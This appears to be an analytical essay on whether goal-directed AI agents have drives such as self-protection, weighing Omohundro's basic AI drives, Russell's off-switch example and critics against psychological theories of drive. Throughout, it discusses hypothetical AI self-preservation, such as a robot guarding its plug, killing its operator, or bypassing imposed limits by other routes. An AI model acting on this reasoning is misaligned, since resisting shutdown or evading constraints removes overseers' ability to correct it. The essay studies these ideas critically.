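# Should goal-directed artificial agents be said to have drives such as self-protection?

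## The claim that machines with goals will protect themselves

In the literature on artificial intelligence, a "drive" usually means a tendency that a system with a goal will show unless something counteracts it. Self-protection is the standard example. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the word this sense in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied on the idea since. Psychologists had long used the same word for an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes an animal to act. Whether an artificial agent has a drive to protect itself depends partly on which sense is meant. It also depends on what a machine must do or contain to literally have goals.

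### The chess robot

Omohundro's case rests on a thought experiment. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his Memphis presentation, he was responding to the roboticist Ron Arkin, who had spoken about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess machine could do harm. He described a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Its builders gave it no instruction about staying switched on, and they assume they can unplug it if it misbehaves.

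Definitions of an agent differ in how much they require. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as something that receives a representation of its environment's state at each time step and acts on that basis. The agent's policy is the rule that links the representation to the action. The textbook notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* define a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of actions, and if a system has a memory, the rule can also depend on its contents. An automatic door meets this undemanding definition of an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a stricter one that few people would apply to a door. On this definition, an artificial agent, very roughly, has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals.

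Omohundro's robot is an agent in Tarsney's sense, and an idealised one. It has a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable that outcome is. It also has a model of the world, which assigns each outcome a probability given each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

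EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest. Omohundro set out what follows for the robot most plainly in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). With the assumptions written out, the reasoning runs:

1. The robot's utility function counts games won and nothing else. Staying intact adds nothing to the count by itself.
2. Before it acts, the robot works out what would probably follow from each action open to it, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility.
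3. Its model of the world includes the plug and the roboticist who may pull it. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the futures in which someone unplugs it score very low.
4. At least one action open to the robot makes unplugging less likely, and costs fewer games than it saves.
5. The robot takes an action of that kind, and so protects itself.

Step 2 describes deliberation, which means choosing an action by modelling and comparing the outcomes of the alternatives. Winning at chess is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying plugged in is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps with the chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival, and that an artificial agent might place none but would still care about survival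 as a means under a fairly wide range of conditions. Omohundro added that if the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, the same calculation favours killing the roboticist, because nothing in the utility function counts against murder.

A made-up example shows how much depends on step 4. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone will unplug it before the first game. It can remove that risk by guarding the plug, but would lose five wins in the time this takes. Doing nothing gives 900 expected wins and guarding the plug gives 995. More generally, the robot guards the plug whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of being unplugged, *V* is the number of wins at stake and *c* is the number of wins given up by guarding. With these figures, it guards the plug whenever the chance of being unplugged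 is above 0.5 per cent.

Much of the dispute over the chess robot is about the size of these three quantities. Omohundro allows for cases where *V* is small or negative. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he sets aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. He discusses another exception in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), his chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on machine superintelligence. The exception is a robot that values good chess played by any system anywhere. It would usually preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's, but it would willingly give way to an equally dedicated system that made better use of the resources.

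In a 2019 online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument as a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee, a human may switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button however small the risk of being switched off, but this holds for every non-zero risk only if pressing has no downside for the robot (*c* = 0). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that the robot's interest in survival vanishes once the coffee arrives (*V* falls to zero), and that no sane designer would leave out safeguard terms, which would raise *c*. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking humans invites retaliation, which also raises *c*. Neither reply affects the logic of the five steps, but they show that the conclusion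 depends on conditions a designer can partly control.

LeCun had gone further in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article with Zador that began the exchange. According to its summary line, AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. This is no reason to expect that the chess robot won't protect itself, because none of the five steps involves an instinct. The robot may still have no instinct and guard its plug only because its calculations favour doing so.

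*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, raises a different objection to step 4. It argues that a chess program searches only through chess moves, so it will never find the option of blocking a roboticist, however well it plays, and that widening the search to actions in the world assumes what Omohundro set out to show. The point about chess programs is correct, but the charge of circularity seems too strong, because Omohundro stipulated a robot that can act in the world and then derived what it would do. Systems with such a range of options now exist. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers can test the prediction directly on language models that have access to tools and multi-step tasks.

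### The insect

In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro extended the claim from systems that deliberate, like the chess robot, to things that do not. He argued that the drives hold "almost as strongly" for systems of bounded rationality as for fully rational ones, because reaching a goal depends so heavily on them. Bounded rationality means doing as well as possible, or well enough, with limited information and computation. As evidence, he wrote that "even simple stimulus-response insects appear to act in self-protective ways" and that they avoid predators expertly although their actions are "completely pre-programmed".

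He had good reason to want the extension, because every real system falls short of the ideal, and an argument that held only for ideal agents would apply to no machine that anyone could build. He estimates that a straightforward calculation of the fully rational action takes on the order of *N* × *S^N* × *A^N* steps, for *N* time steps, *S* possible sensations and *A* possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second some 30,000 years.

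A stimulus-response system is about the simplest system that can react to anything. It has no memory and no model, and its action is a fixed function of its present input. Omohundro's example is an agent on a grid that senses only whether each of its two coordinates is negative, zero or positive. There is a reward at the centre and punishment at the outskirts. The agent can receive nine different inputs, so a table of nine entries, each with a step toward the centre, gives the best possible behaviour. The agent would keep clear of the dangerous edge wherever it started, but nothing in the table represents the edge, harm or the agent itself.

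The insect, as Omohundro describes it, does not get past the second of the five steps. It does not estimate what would happen if it stayed put, and it has no model in which a predator could appear as a threat to some further project. In his one-sentence summary from 2016, Omohundro writes that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". A system that does not reason cannot draw that conclusion, so if it behaves as though it had, its behavior must have another explanation.

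The insect also differs from the chess robot in where its self-protection comes from. The robot was striking because it protected itself even though its builders had not designed it to. The insect's escape response is built in, so it is poor evidence that self-protection will emerge in a machine built for something else. Omohundro could answer that the comparison happened earlier, through natural selection, and that the insect inherited the result; he calls such a creature a rationally-shaped system. That may rescue the claim, but it also changes it, because the goal that self-protection serves might then belong to the process that shaped the insect rather than to the insect.

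Omohundro's earlier statements were narrower. In the 2007 abstract he wrote of "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". His Memphis talk also covered systems of any architecture, including neural networks and theorem provers, provided they were powerful enough. When he explained there why a system would want to get clear about its own goals, he assumed that it could to some degree model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. By 2016 he was applying the drives to anything that tries to accomplish something, including insect hives, bacteria, committees and companies. Bostrom, by contrast, held that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he wrote mainly about superintelligence. On his account, the prediction should be much weaker for the insect than for the chess robot. Omohundro's phrase "almost as strongly" implies that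 it is hardly weaker at all, but he offers no measure of strength that could show which of them is right.

Eden and colleagues printed a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach directly after the chapter. Allen and Wallach object that Omohundro credits advanced animals with deliberative reasoning but gives no criteria for testing whether an animal deliberates. His own examples support the objection. He credits bacteria with storing learned information about their environments, but a page later treats insects, which have brains, as mere stimulus-response systems. Allen and Wallach also doubt that the chess robot's violence would really maximise its expected utility, and they accuse Omohundro of assuming that a machine will do whatever it is able to do. That accusation is unfair in the case of the chess robot, which has a motive because it stands to lose games.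 Another of their objections is harder to answer. They write that the thesis ends up "predicting nothing but allowing everything" if "as rational as possible" can describe any organism that gets by on simple rules of thumb.

### Three separate questions

The sentence about insects combines questions that need separate answers, including what a drive is. If a drive is a tendency that goals produce by default, the mechanism behind it is irrelevant, and an insect with a goal could have one as well as any robot could. If a drive is an internal state that builds up with a need and subsides when the animal meets it, a pure stimulus-response insect has none, because it has no state to build up. More surprisingly, the chess robot as Omohundro describes it has no drive in this sense either, because only a probability rises in it as the roboticist approaches.

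It is unclear whether self-protective behaviour alone shows that a system has a drive, or even a goal. The robot that guards its plug and the grid agent that keeps away from the edge both avoid harm, and someone who watched them only in familiar conditions could not tell which one was comparing possible futures. Biologists face the same difficulty with simple organisms. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports that researchers who study adaptive behaviour in creatures without nervous systems still disagree about whether it should be described in terms of cognition and agency at all.

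Tarsney traces many worries about AI risk to the claims that artificial agents will tend by default to want things their makers do not want them to want, and that it is hard to be sure before deployment that these tendencies are gone. The usual first example is self-preservation, which is useful for almost any other goal. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between a goal being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. He notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank. He adds that the usual argument from usefulness to pursuit assumes that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made the related objection that such predictions hold only for one kind of design, which has explicit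 goal statements and calculates expected utility.

If Omohundro is right about insects, Loosemore's objection is much weaker when applied to self-protection, since an insect protects itself without having goal statements. But the insect's self-protection is much less alarming than the chess robot's. A fixed response works against the kinds of danger that shaped it, while the robot can calculate a response to any danger its model can represent, including a roboticist who has never touched the plug before, and can choose a countermeasure that nobody has seen.

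## What a drive is

### Hunger, habit and the word "drive"

Historians of psychology usually credit Robert Woodworth, an American experimental psychologist, with introducing the word "drive" to the field. In *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) he borrowed it from machinery, where the mechanism determines how the parts move and the drive is the power that moves them. Woodworth thought that explaining behaviour required both. In his example of a baseball pitcher, the mechanism explains how the pitcher aims, judges the distance and times his movements. The drive explains why he is pitching at all, why he pitches better on some days than on others, and why he tries harder against some batters than others.

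Woodworth held that a drive is a mechanism rather than a mysterious extra force. It is already active and can set other mechanisms going, as hunger keeps an animal searching while the sights and smells it responds to come and go. This definition is not limited to living things. It excludes Omohundro's pre-programmed insect, which has no such inner condition. Real insects may have one, as experiments on persistent defensive states in flies suggest.

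Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, turned the contrast into arithmetic in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He called the strength of an animal's tendency to make a response its reaction potential (*E*). It depends on habit strength (*H*), which past rewards build up, and on drive (*D*), which grows with the animal's needs:

*E* = *H* × *D*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rat has learned to get food by pressing a bar (*H* = 0.8) and, less well, by pulling a chain (*H* = 0.3), and that it responds only when the reaction potential is above 10. After a large meal, *D* is zero, so both potentials are zero and the rat does neither, although it has forgotten nothing. When *D* rises to 20, the potentials are 16 and 6, so the rat presses the bar. When *D* is 50, they are 40 and 15, so the rat will also pull the chain if the bar is out of reach.

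Because Hull's formula multiplies habit by drive, it predicts that extra training will make more difference to a hungry rat than to a well-fed one, whereas adding them would predict the same difference in both. Hull relied on experiments by S. B. Williams and C. T. Perin, who trained rats to press a bar for food, then stopped the food and counted how often each rat pressed before it gave up. Some rats had gone 22 hours without eating and others only three. More training led to more presses, and the increase was larger in the hungrier rats, as predicted.

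Hull also had every need add to the same *D*, so hunger would energise whatever the animal habitually did, while internal sensations steered it towards food or water. Evidence counted against this part of the theory. For instance, a thirsty rat eats less dry food, though a general rise in drive should make it eat more. Hull later added a factor for the size of the reward, since need alone could not explain why animals work harder for more food.

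*D* is an intervening variable, something unobservable that a theorist places between observable causes and observable behaviour, so it needs some justification. Neal Miller, another Yale psychologist, gave the standard one in a 1959 essay, using thirst as his example. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution. The thirst then affects how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water. A theory that connects each cause directly to each effect needs nine links, while a theory that includes thirst needs six, three from the causes to thirst and three from thirst to the effects.

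Connecting *m* causes directly to *n* effects takes *m* × *n* links, while connecting them through one intermediate variable takes *m* + *n*. With two of each there is no saving, and with a single trigger and a single response the extra variable makes the theory longer. So a robot's backing away whenever its bumper touches something is no reason to say it has a drive, even if its designers have called a line of its code "fear". A theory with one intermediate variable also predicts that the effects rise and fall together whichever cause is at work, and if they do not, the theory needs more than one such variable.

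The British ethologist Robert Hinde pressed that point in papers of 1959 and 1960. Different measures of what looked like one drive often agreed poorly, so he thought it risky to assume a single state behind all of an animal's feeding or all of its fighting. *Energy Models of Motivation* (1960) also criticised Sigmund Freud, William McDougall, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen for writing as though behaviour used up a kind of energy. In Lorenz's version, the energy collects like water in a tank until a suitable stimulus opens the valve. Hinde objected that this way of thinking confuses a metaphor with physical energy and wrongly explains why behaviour stops. An animal often stops because of what it perceives, rather than because it has run out of energy. A bird, for example, may stop building when it perceives that its nest is finished.

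Both criticisms matter for machines. "Self-protection" could cover guarding a plug, making backups, avoiding heat and distrusting strangers, and a machine might do each of these for unrelated reasons. Omohundro's 2012 chapter lists separate drives of this kind, including a "hardening drive" toward a stronger physical structure, a "redundancy drive" toward duplicate records and a "dispersion drive" toward spreading out in space. In a rat with one protective state, any sort of threat should strengthen all its protective behaviors together. A warning about a failing disk should lead the chess robot to make more backups but not to guard its plug more closely, because it works out the value of each precaution separately.

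Hinde's doubts made people more careful with the concept of drive but did not end its use. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge reviewed its history in *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), including what an animal has to do before an observer should credit it with motivation and not just a reflex. Under Philip Teitelbaum's criterion of flexibility, the animal must be able to reach the same goal by a new, learned action when the usual one stops working. Alan Epstein also required signs that the animal expects the goal before reaching it, and signs of affect, meaning an emotional reaction to getting or missing it. These criteria are stricter than Hull's. A rat whose *D* multiplies a fixed set of habits has a drive by Hull's formula, but it would fail Teitelbaum's test if it could never learn a new way to get food.

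Berridge also reviews the evidence against Hull's idea that reward is the reduction of a drive. Electrical stimulation of some parts of a rat's brain makes the rat eat, as though it had become hungry. If hunger were simply something to get rid of, rats should work to turn the current off, but they work to turn it on. This is a serious problem for drive reduction as a theory of rats, but a machine can still be built to work that way, and there is now a precise method for doing so.

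### A drive for a robot's battery

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and normally the designer decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead define primary rewards as outcomes that meet physiological needs. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises the theory, the animal's present condition is a point in a space that has one dimension for each variable the body regulates. The animal's drive is the distance from that point to the set point, the condition the body maintains.

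For a single variable, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives the drive as a power of the deviation. If *h*\* is the set point and *h* the present level, then

*D*(*h*) = |*h*\* − *h*|^(*n*/*m*)

where *n* and *m* are adjustable numbers that control how steeply drive grows with need. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

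*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

This is easy to apply to a robot. Let the set point be a battery at 80 per cent, a sensible choice because many batteries wear faster when they stay full. Measure the deviation in steps of ten percentage points and let *n*/*m* be 2, so that drive is the square of the deviation. A robot at 20 per cent is six steps away, and its drive is 36. It reaches a charger and gains 20 points, which leaves it four steps away with a drive of 16. The reward is 36 − 16 = 20. The same 20 points are worth less to a robot that needs them less:

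| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 60% | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 60% | 80% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The last row is the robot's equivalent of overeating. The confusion Hinde complained about doesn't arise with the robot, because its drive rises as its physical energy falls.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks rewards defined in this way is thereby seeking physiological stability. A version of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a number below 1. Write *D*₀ for the drive now, *D*₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring drives, so most terms combine when the discounted rewards are added up, and the total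 is

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by making the later drives small, and the earliest of these count most. If γ were exactly 1, the differences would cancel and only the first and last drives would matter, so the agent would gain nothing by recharging early rather than late.

Researchers have built artificial agents of this kind. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the scheme to simulated agents whose environment includes the dynamics of their own bodies. It links the approach to the older theory that motivated behaviour originates in homeostasis, which keeps vital internal states within narrow limits.

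The battery robot can therefore literally have a drive as an internal state. A variable inside it rises as its charge falls and drops when it recharges. This variable can prompt several behaviours, such as looking for a charger, moving more slowly or abandoning a distant errand. But the formula alone does not guarantee that the robot has such a state. An engineer could calculate *D* on a separate computer during training and then install the finished policy in a robot that senses only walls and light. That robot might still drift towards chargers, because they tend to stand in lit corners, but no variable inside it would rise as its charge fell. The robot itself has the drive only if its policy still receives its charge, or some signal of it, as an input after training ends.

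The robot would meet Berridge's criterion of flexibility if it could learn a new route when someone moved the charger. It would arguably meet the criterion of expectation if it had learned to predict how much a charger would help. The equations give no evidence about whether the robot feels anything about its battery, so they leave open whether it meets the criterion of affect.

Having such a drive also does little to make the robot protect itself from people. Suppose the designer treats being off as the end of all reward and penalty, and the robot is at its set point, so *D*₀ is zero. The total above is then at most zero, so the robot cannot expect to gain anything by staying on. If its charge slips to 60 per cent and it recharges one step later, it loses 4 and then gains 4, but with γ at 0.9 the gain counts for only 3.6. The robot would have done slightly better if someone had switched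 it off at the set point. At 20 per cent charge, by contrast, three visits to the charger in a row would bring it about 34 units of discounted reward, so it would have good reason to stay on until it had made them. A designer could change these results by scoring the off state as a severe deficiency. The robot therefore has a well-defined drive in the psychologists' sense, but whether it resists being switched off depends on its battery level and on how the designer scores the off state.

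### Omohundro's definitions

Omohundro meant something else by the word, although he kept the association with animals. In his Memphis talk, he said that some features of the architecture that powerful systems will converge on are "analogous to human drives". In the 2007 abstract, he defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the 2013 version, he explains that he calls certain instrumental subgoals drives because they appear in many kinds of systems, and that they resemble human and animal drives in that a system acts on them unless something contradicts them.

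None of these definitions includes a state that rises and falls. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the word "drive" is short and evocative but could mislead, because it suggests that an instrumental goal influences a machine as a craving influences a person, by a felt tug that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that nobody would normally speak of a "drive" to fill in a tax return, although filling one in serves almost any goal that a person in a modern society might have.

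In the 2012 chapter Omohundro added that the drives are "economic": a system does not have to obey them, but it loses something if it doesn't. This separates his drives from both reflexes and cravings. It also suggests measuring a drive's strength by how much the system would lose by disobeying it, though he does not develop this idea. In the earlier example, the chess robot would lose 95 expected wins by leaving its plug unguarded, so on this reading 95 wins is the strength of its drive to guard the plug. If guarding the plug would lose more wins than it saves, the robot has no drive to guard it. The drive need not involve any inner pressure.

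A loss has to be a loss for someone, though. The chess robot would win fewer games, and its own utility function counts wins. A stimulus-response insect that ignored its escape response would die, but this would be a loss by its own standards only if it has standards, and Omohundro's definition does not settle whether it does.

The definitions also mix three kinds of claim. A drive can be an instrumental goal that a particular agent has adopted, such as keeping its plug in the wall. It can be that agent's disposition to protect itself when the occasion arises. Or it can be a regularity across possible designs, such as a possible tendency of most systems with goals to protect themselves. Omohundro's chess robot example combines all three, because the robot plans to keep its plug in, would do so again, and stands in for nearly every other machine with a goal. In other cases, one kind of claim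 can be true without the others.

A robot built only to play one exhibition game at noon might detect a loose cable at eleven, predict that it would miss the game if the cable came out, and fix it. It would have the instrumental goal of staying on, but only until the game ended. After that it would not resist being unplugged, so it would have no standing disposition to protect itself. Its behaviour at eleven would also be no evidence of what most other designs would do.

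An ordinary laptop has only the disposition. When its processor gets too hot, a circuit reliably slows it down, but the laptop has not adopted cooling as a means to any end. The circuit also does not support the kind of regularity Omohundro describes. Such circuits are common because engineers install them, whereas his drives are supposed to appear in machines whose builders never thought of them.

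Goal-directed machines can tend to protect themselves even if a given machine has neither the goal nor the disposition to do so. Suppose that 95 out of a hundred robots, with goals drawn from some long list, would guard their plugs. The battery robot, resting at 80 per cent with nothing to gain from staying on, could be one of the other five. It would be a mistake to conclude from the general tendency that this robot has a drive to protect itself.

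Readers of work on "basic AI drives" can easily confuse these claims. They may mistake an argument about most possible designs for a description of something inside the next machine, and the word "drive", which psychologists used for hunger, makes that mistake easier. The confusion can also produce circular explanations. If a drive is only a disposition, then to say that a machine resisted being switched off because of its drive for self-protection is only to say that it resisted because it tends to resist. The instrumental reading does explain the resistance, by naming the goal and the calculation that led from that goal to resisting shutdown, but someone then has to show that the machine made such a calculation.

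### What would count as counteracting a drive

The clause "unless explicitly counteracted" makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. A machine that resists being switched off confirms the claim, but if a machine doesn't resist, a defender can say that something counteracted the drive. If the defender may identify the counteracting factor after the fact, no observation could count against the claim.

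The word "explicitly", if taken seriously, limits this freedom because it implies that an engineer could identify the counteracting factor in advance. In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro gives the example of a system whose values allow it to run only on particular hardware, for a set period and on a fixed energy budget. He also suggests, as a general fallback, that a system should turn itself off if anything is not as expected. An experimenter can compare two machines that differ only in whether they have such a feature. Suppose the builders credit the chess robot with 1,000 wins whenever someone unplugs it before its first game. Doing nothing now gives 1,000 expected wins and guarding the plug still gives 995, so the robot leaves the plug alone. If the builders remove the credit and the robot still leaves the plug alone, the prediction has failed for that robot.

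The economic definition also predicts how much an agent will protect itself. With the original figures, the robot should guard its plug only while the chance of being unplugged is above 0.5 per cent. A machine that guarded its plug equally hard at every level of risk might well be self-protective, but it would not fit Omohundro's account.

Omohundro distinguishes blocking a behaviour from removing the tendency behind it, which suggests a further test. The 2012 chapter uses the example of giving the chess robot a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, to stop it robbing people there. The robot still has a use for money, so it robs them from just outside that distance. In the Memphis talk, he makes the same point about a system with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code, which might build other agents to do the modified computations for it. If a drive is an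 instrumental goal, then closing one route should increase the use of others. Blocking a reflex does not have this effect. If the laptop's cooling circuit is disabled, the laptop overheats and does not switch to another way of staying cool.

This makes the clause testable for machines whose goals somebody wrote down. Its meaning is much less clear for a neural network that acquired its behaviour in training. Nobody wrote an explicit term into the network, but thousands of training examples may have pushed it towards or away from accepting interruption. Unless an investigator had an independent way to tell which had happened, the clause could be used to explain away any result that contradicted the claim.

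The battery robot at its set point is a mild problem for the claim that systems have these drives by default. It lacks self-protection even though nobody set out to counteract it, and keeping a quantity at a fixed level is among the most common jobs that engineers give to machines. Omohundro could treat the robot as one of his exceptions, or could say that ending the score at switch-off counteracted the drive. The second reply seems strained, because the designer made that choice for convenience, without thinking about self-protection. He would do better to stress that he claims only that *almost* every sufficiently powerful system will have the drives. One counterexample doesn't refute that claim, but "almost every" has no definite meaning until someone supplies a way of counting designs.

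### "Of any design"

Omohundro wrote that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". Richard Loosemore objects to that phrase. He says the prediction fits only one design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. In this design, knowledge and goals are both statements built from symbols with clear meanings, and a separate component breaks the goals into subgoals.

Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system. Its basic elements need not represent anything, and each has active mechanisms of its own. They keep changing state to satisfy a great many weak constraints, no one of which has to be met. Motivation works in the same way, so the system's behavior depends on a large amount of context, and a single badly worded goal statement cannot control it. Loosemore thinks this design describes human thought better than the logical one does, and he counts the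 world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of it. He found no working example of the logical design at the human level.

He also thinks that the logical design defeats itself. To be as single-minded as the chess robot, a machine would have to act as though its conclusions could not be wrong. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and its reasoning is cut short by limited resources. Loosemore's longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that the doomsday arguments assume without justification that efficiency comes before everything else. He writes that it would be trivial to put efficiency far down a machine's list of priorities, and to include code that checks with the programmers before the machine acts on a strange plan.

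Part of this criticism is aimed at a position Omohundro did not take. In another version, Loosemore says Omohundro believes that every AI will turn into a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed". But the passage Loosemore quotes as evidence begins "Without special precautions", and it is central to Omohundro's definition that designers can counteract the drives. They could do so, for example, with code that makes a machine consult its programmers and treat their answer as final.

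The argument from fallibility does not work against self-protection either. Suppose the chess robot has only 50 per cent confidence in the reasoning that tells it to guard the plug, and that guarding achieves nothing if the reasoning is wrong. The expected benefit of guarding falls from 100 wins to 50, but guarding still loses the robot only five. Leaving the plug alone would make sense only if the robot put the chance that its reasoning is sound below 5 per cent. Doubt about facts and inferences therefore weakens the drive without removing it. The drive could disappear if the robot doubted whether it had the right *goal*, because it might then take the roboticist's approach as evidence of a mistake in that goal and do best to let itself be unplugged. But a designer has to build that kind of doubt in. A reader who commented on Loosemore's essay gave the example of a machine programmed to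 maximise some quantity B001. The machine may understand perfectly well that its makers meant B002, but it has no reason to switch, since B001 is what it was programmed to care about.

The best reply on Omohundro's behalf to the example of the swarm is that "of any design" describes only where systems start. In the Memphis talk he argued that machines without a utility function acquire something like one, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and fuel by their own standards. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such loops, and Omohundro thinks it will end up behaving as though it maximised expected utility. Neural networks and theorem provers would then arrive at the same drives despite their different designs.

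That reply applies only to systems that can revise themselves and have reason to. A swarm will not make its preferences consistent if it never examines them, and it gains nothing by doing so if it never meets a situation in which they conflict. Omohundro concedes something close to this when he says that economic competition and evolution act only on the irrationalities that competitors currently exploit. He expects self-improving machines to go further and repair flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but that prediction covers only one class of machines.

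Human beings, Loosemore's seven billion examples of a swarm-like system, pose a problem for both him and Omohundro. They have no explicit utility function and hold many weak, conflicting motives, yet they generally take good care to stay alive. So self-protection does not depend on the logical design, and Loosemore's alternative gives no assurance that a machine will lack it. But evolution has given people a direct fear of death, which they would presumably feel even if they had no further projects for death to interrupt. Their example therefore supports the prediction that a swarm-like system can protect itself, but not Omohundro's explanation of why it would. An engineer who built such a system without that evolutionary history also could not predict its behaviour from that of humans.

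## Goal-directed behaviour without deliberation

Omohundro attributes his drives to systems that have goals, so his claim about insects depends on what counts as having a goal. If a system must deliberate to have a goal, by modelling and comparing the outcomes of different actions, then the chess robot has one and the pre-programmed insect doesn't. But few people who have worked on the question use this criterion. Some attribute goals to homing torpedoes, and others deny that a well-trained rat presses a lever in order to get food.

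### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines, such as torpedoes, are purposeful in themselves, whatever their makers wanted them for. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to something else. They admit that this definition is vague, so they tie purpose to the mechanism of negative feedback. A system has negative feedback when the gap between its present state and the goal controls its next action in a way that tends to close the gap. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is purposeful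 in this sense. A clock isn't purposeful, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't head towards any final state.

The arithmetic of feedback is simple. Suppose a heating and cooling system corrects a fixed multiple *k* of the gap between the temperature and its setting every ten minutes. If *e* is the gap now, the gap ten minutes later is

*e*(next) = (1 − *k*) × *e*

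If the room is 8 degrees too cold and *k* is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If *k* is 2.5, the system overshoots, and the room goes from 8 degrees too cold to 12 too warm, then 18 too cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that feedback also guides voluntary human movement.

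Nothing in this mechanism deliberates, and the essay treats even prediction as optional. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Very fast movements are harder to fit into this account. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its nerves to correct the movement on the way. The essay lists the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims can be reconciled if a single look at the frog before the strike counts as the necessary signal. But then nearly any aimed reaction to a stimulus counts as purposeful, and purpose no longer requires correcting an error.

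In their essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that a perfectly still object, such as a boulder in a river, would then "behave" whenever things moved around it. He was right about the definition, but his objection doesn't undermine their account of purpose, because they allow purpose only in active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy.

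The energy condition also excludes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The ball otherwise seems goal-directed, since it returns to the same place from any starting point and rolls back further when someone pushes it further up the side. But the condition excludes too much. The essay's own example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, which uses energy from the air. A vulture riding a rising current towards a carcass would therefore have no purpose while it soared.

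Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that no later version of the feedback account has ruled out the ball while also handling two further problems. The first is that a goal that no longer exists cannot send signals, yet a salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. The second is that it is often unclear which of several results is *the* goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day so that the light around them stays roughly constant. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton respond to light, but they benefit from something that goes with the light. Wright took this to be oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be safety from predators.

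The second problem matters a good deal for self-protection, because feedback can show that a system regulates light, heat or distance without showing that its own safety is one of its goals. A robot that steers away from hot surfaces may have the sole goal of keeping its temperature reading low, and stay intact as a side effect.

### Achieving, seeking and being directed by a goal

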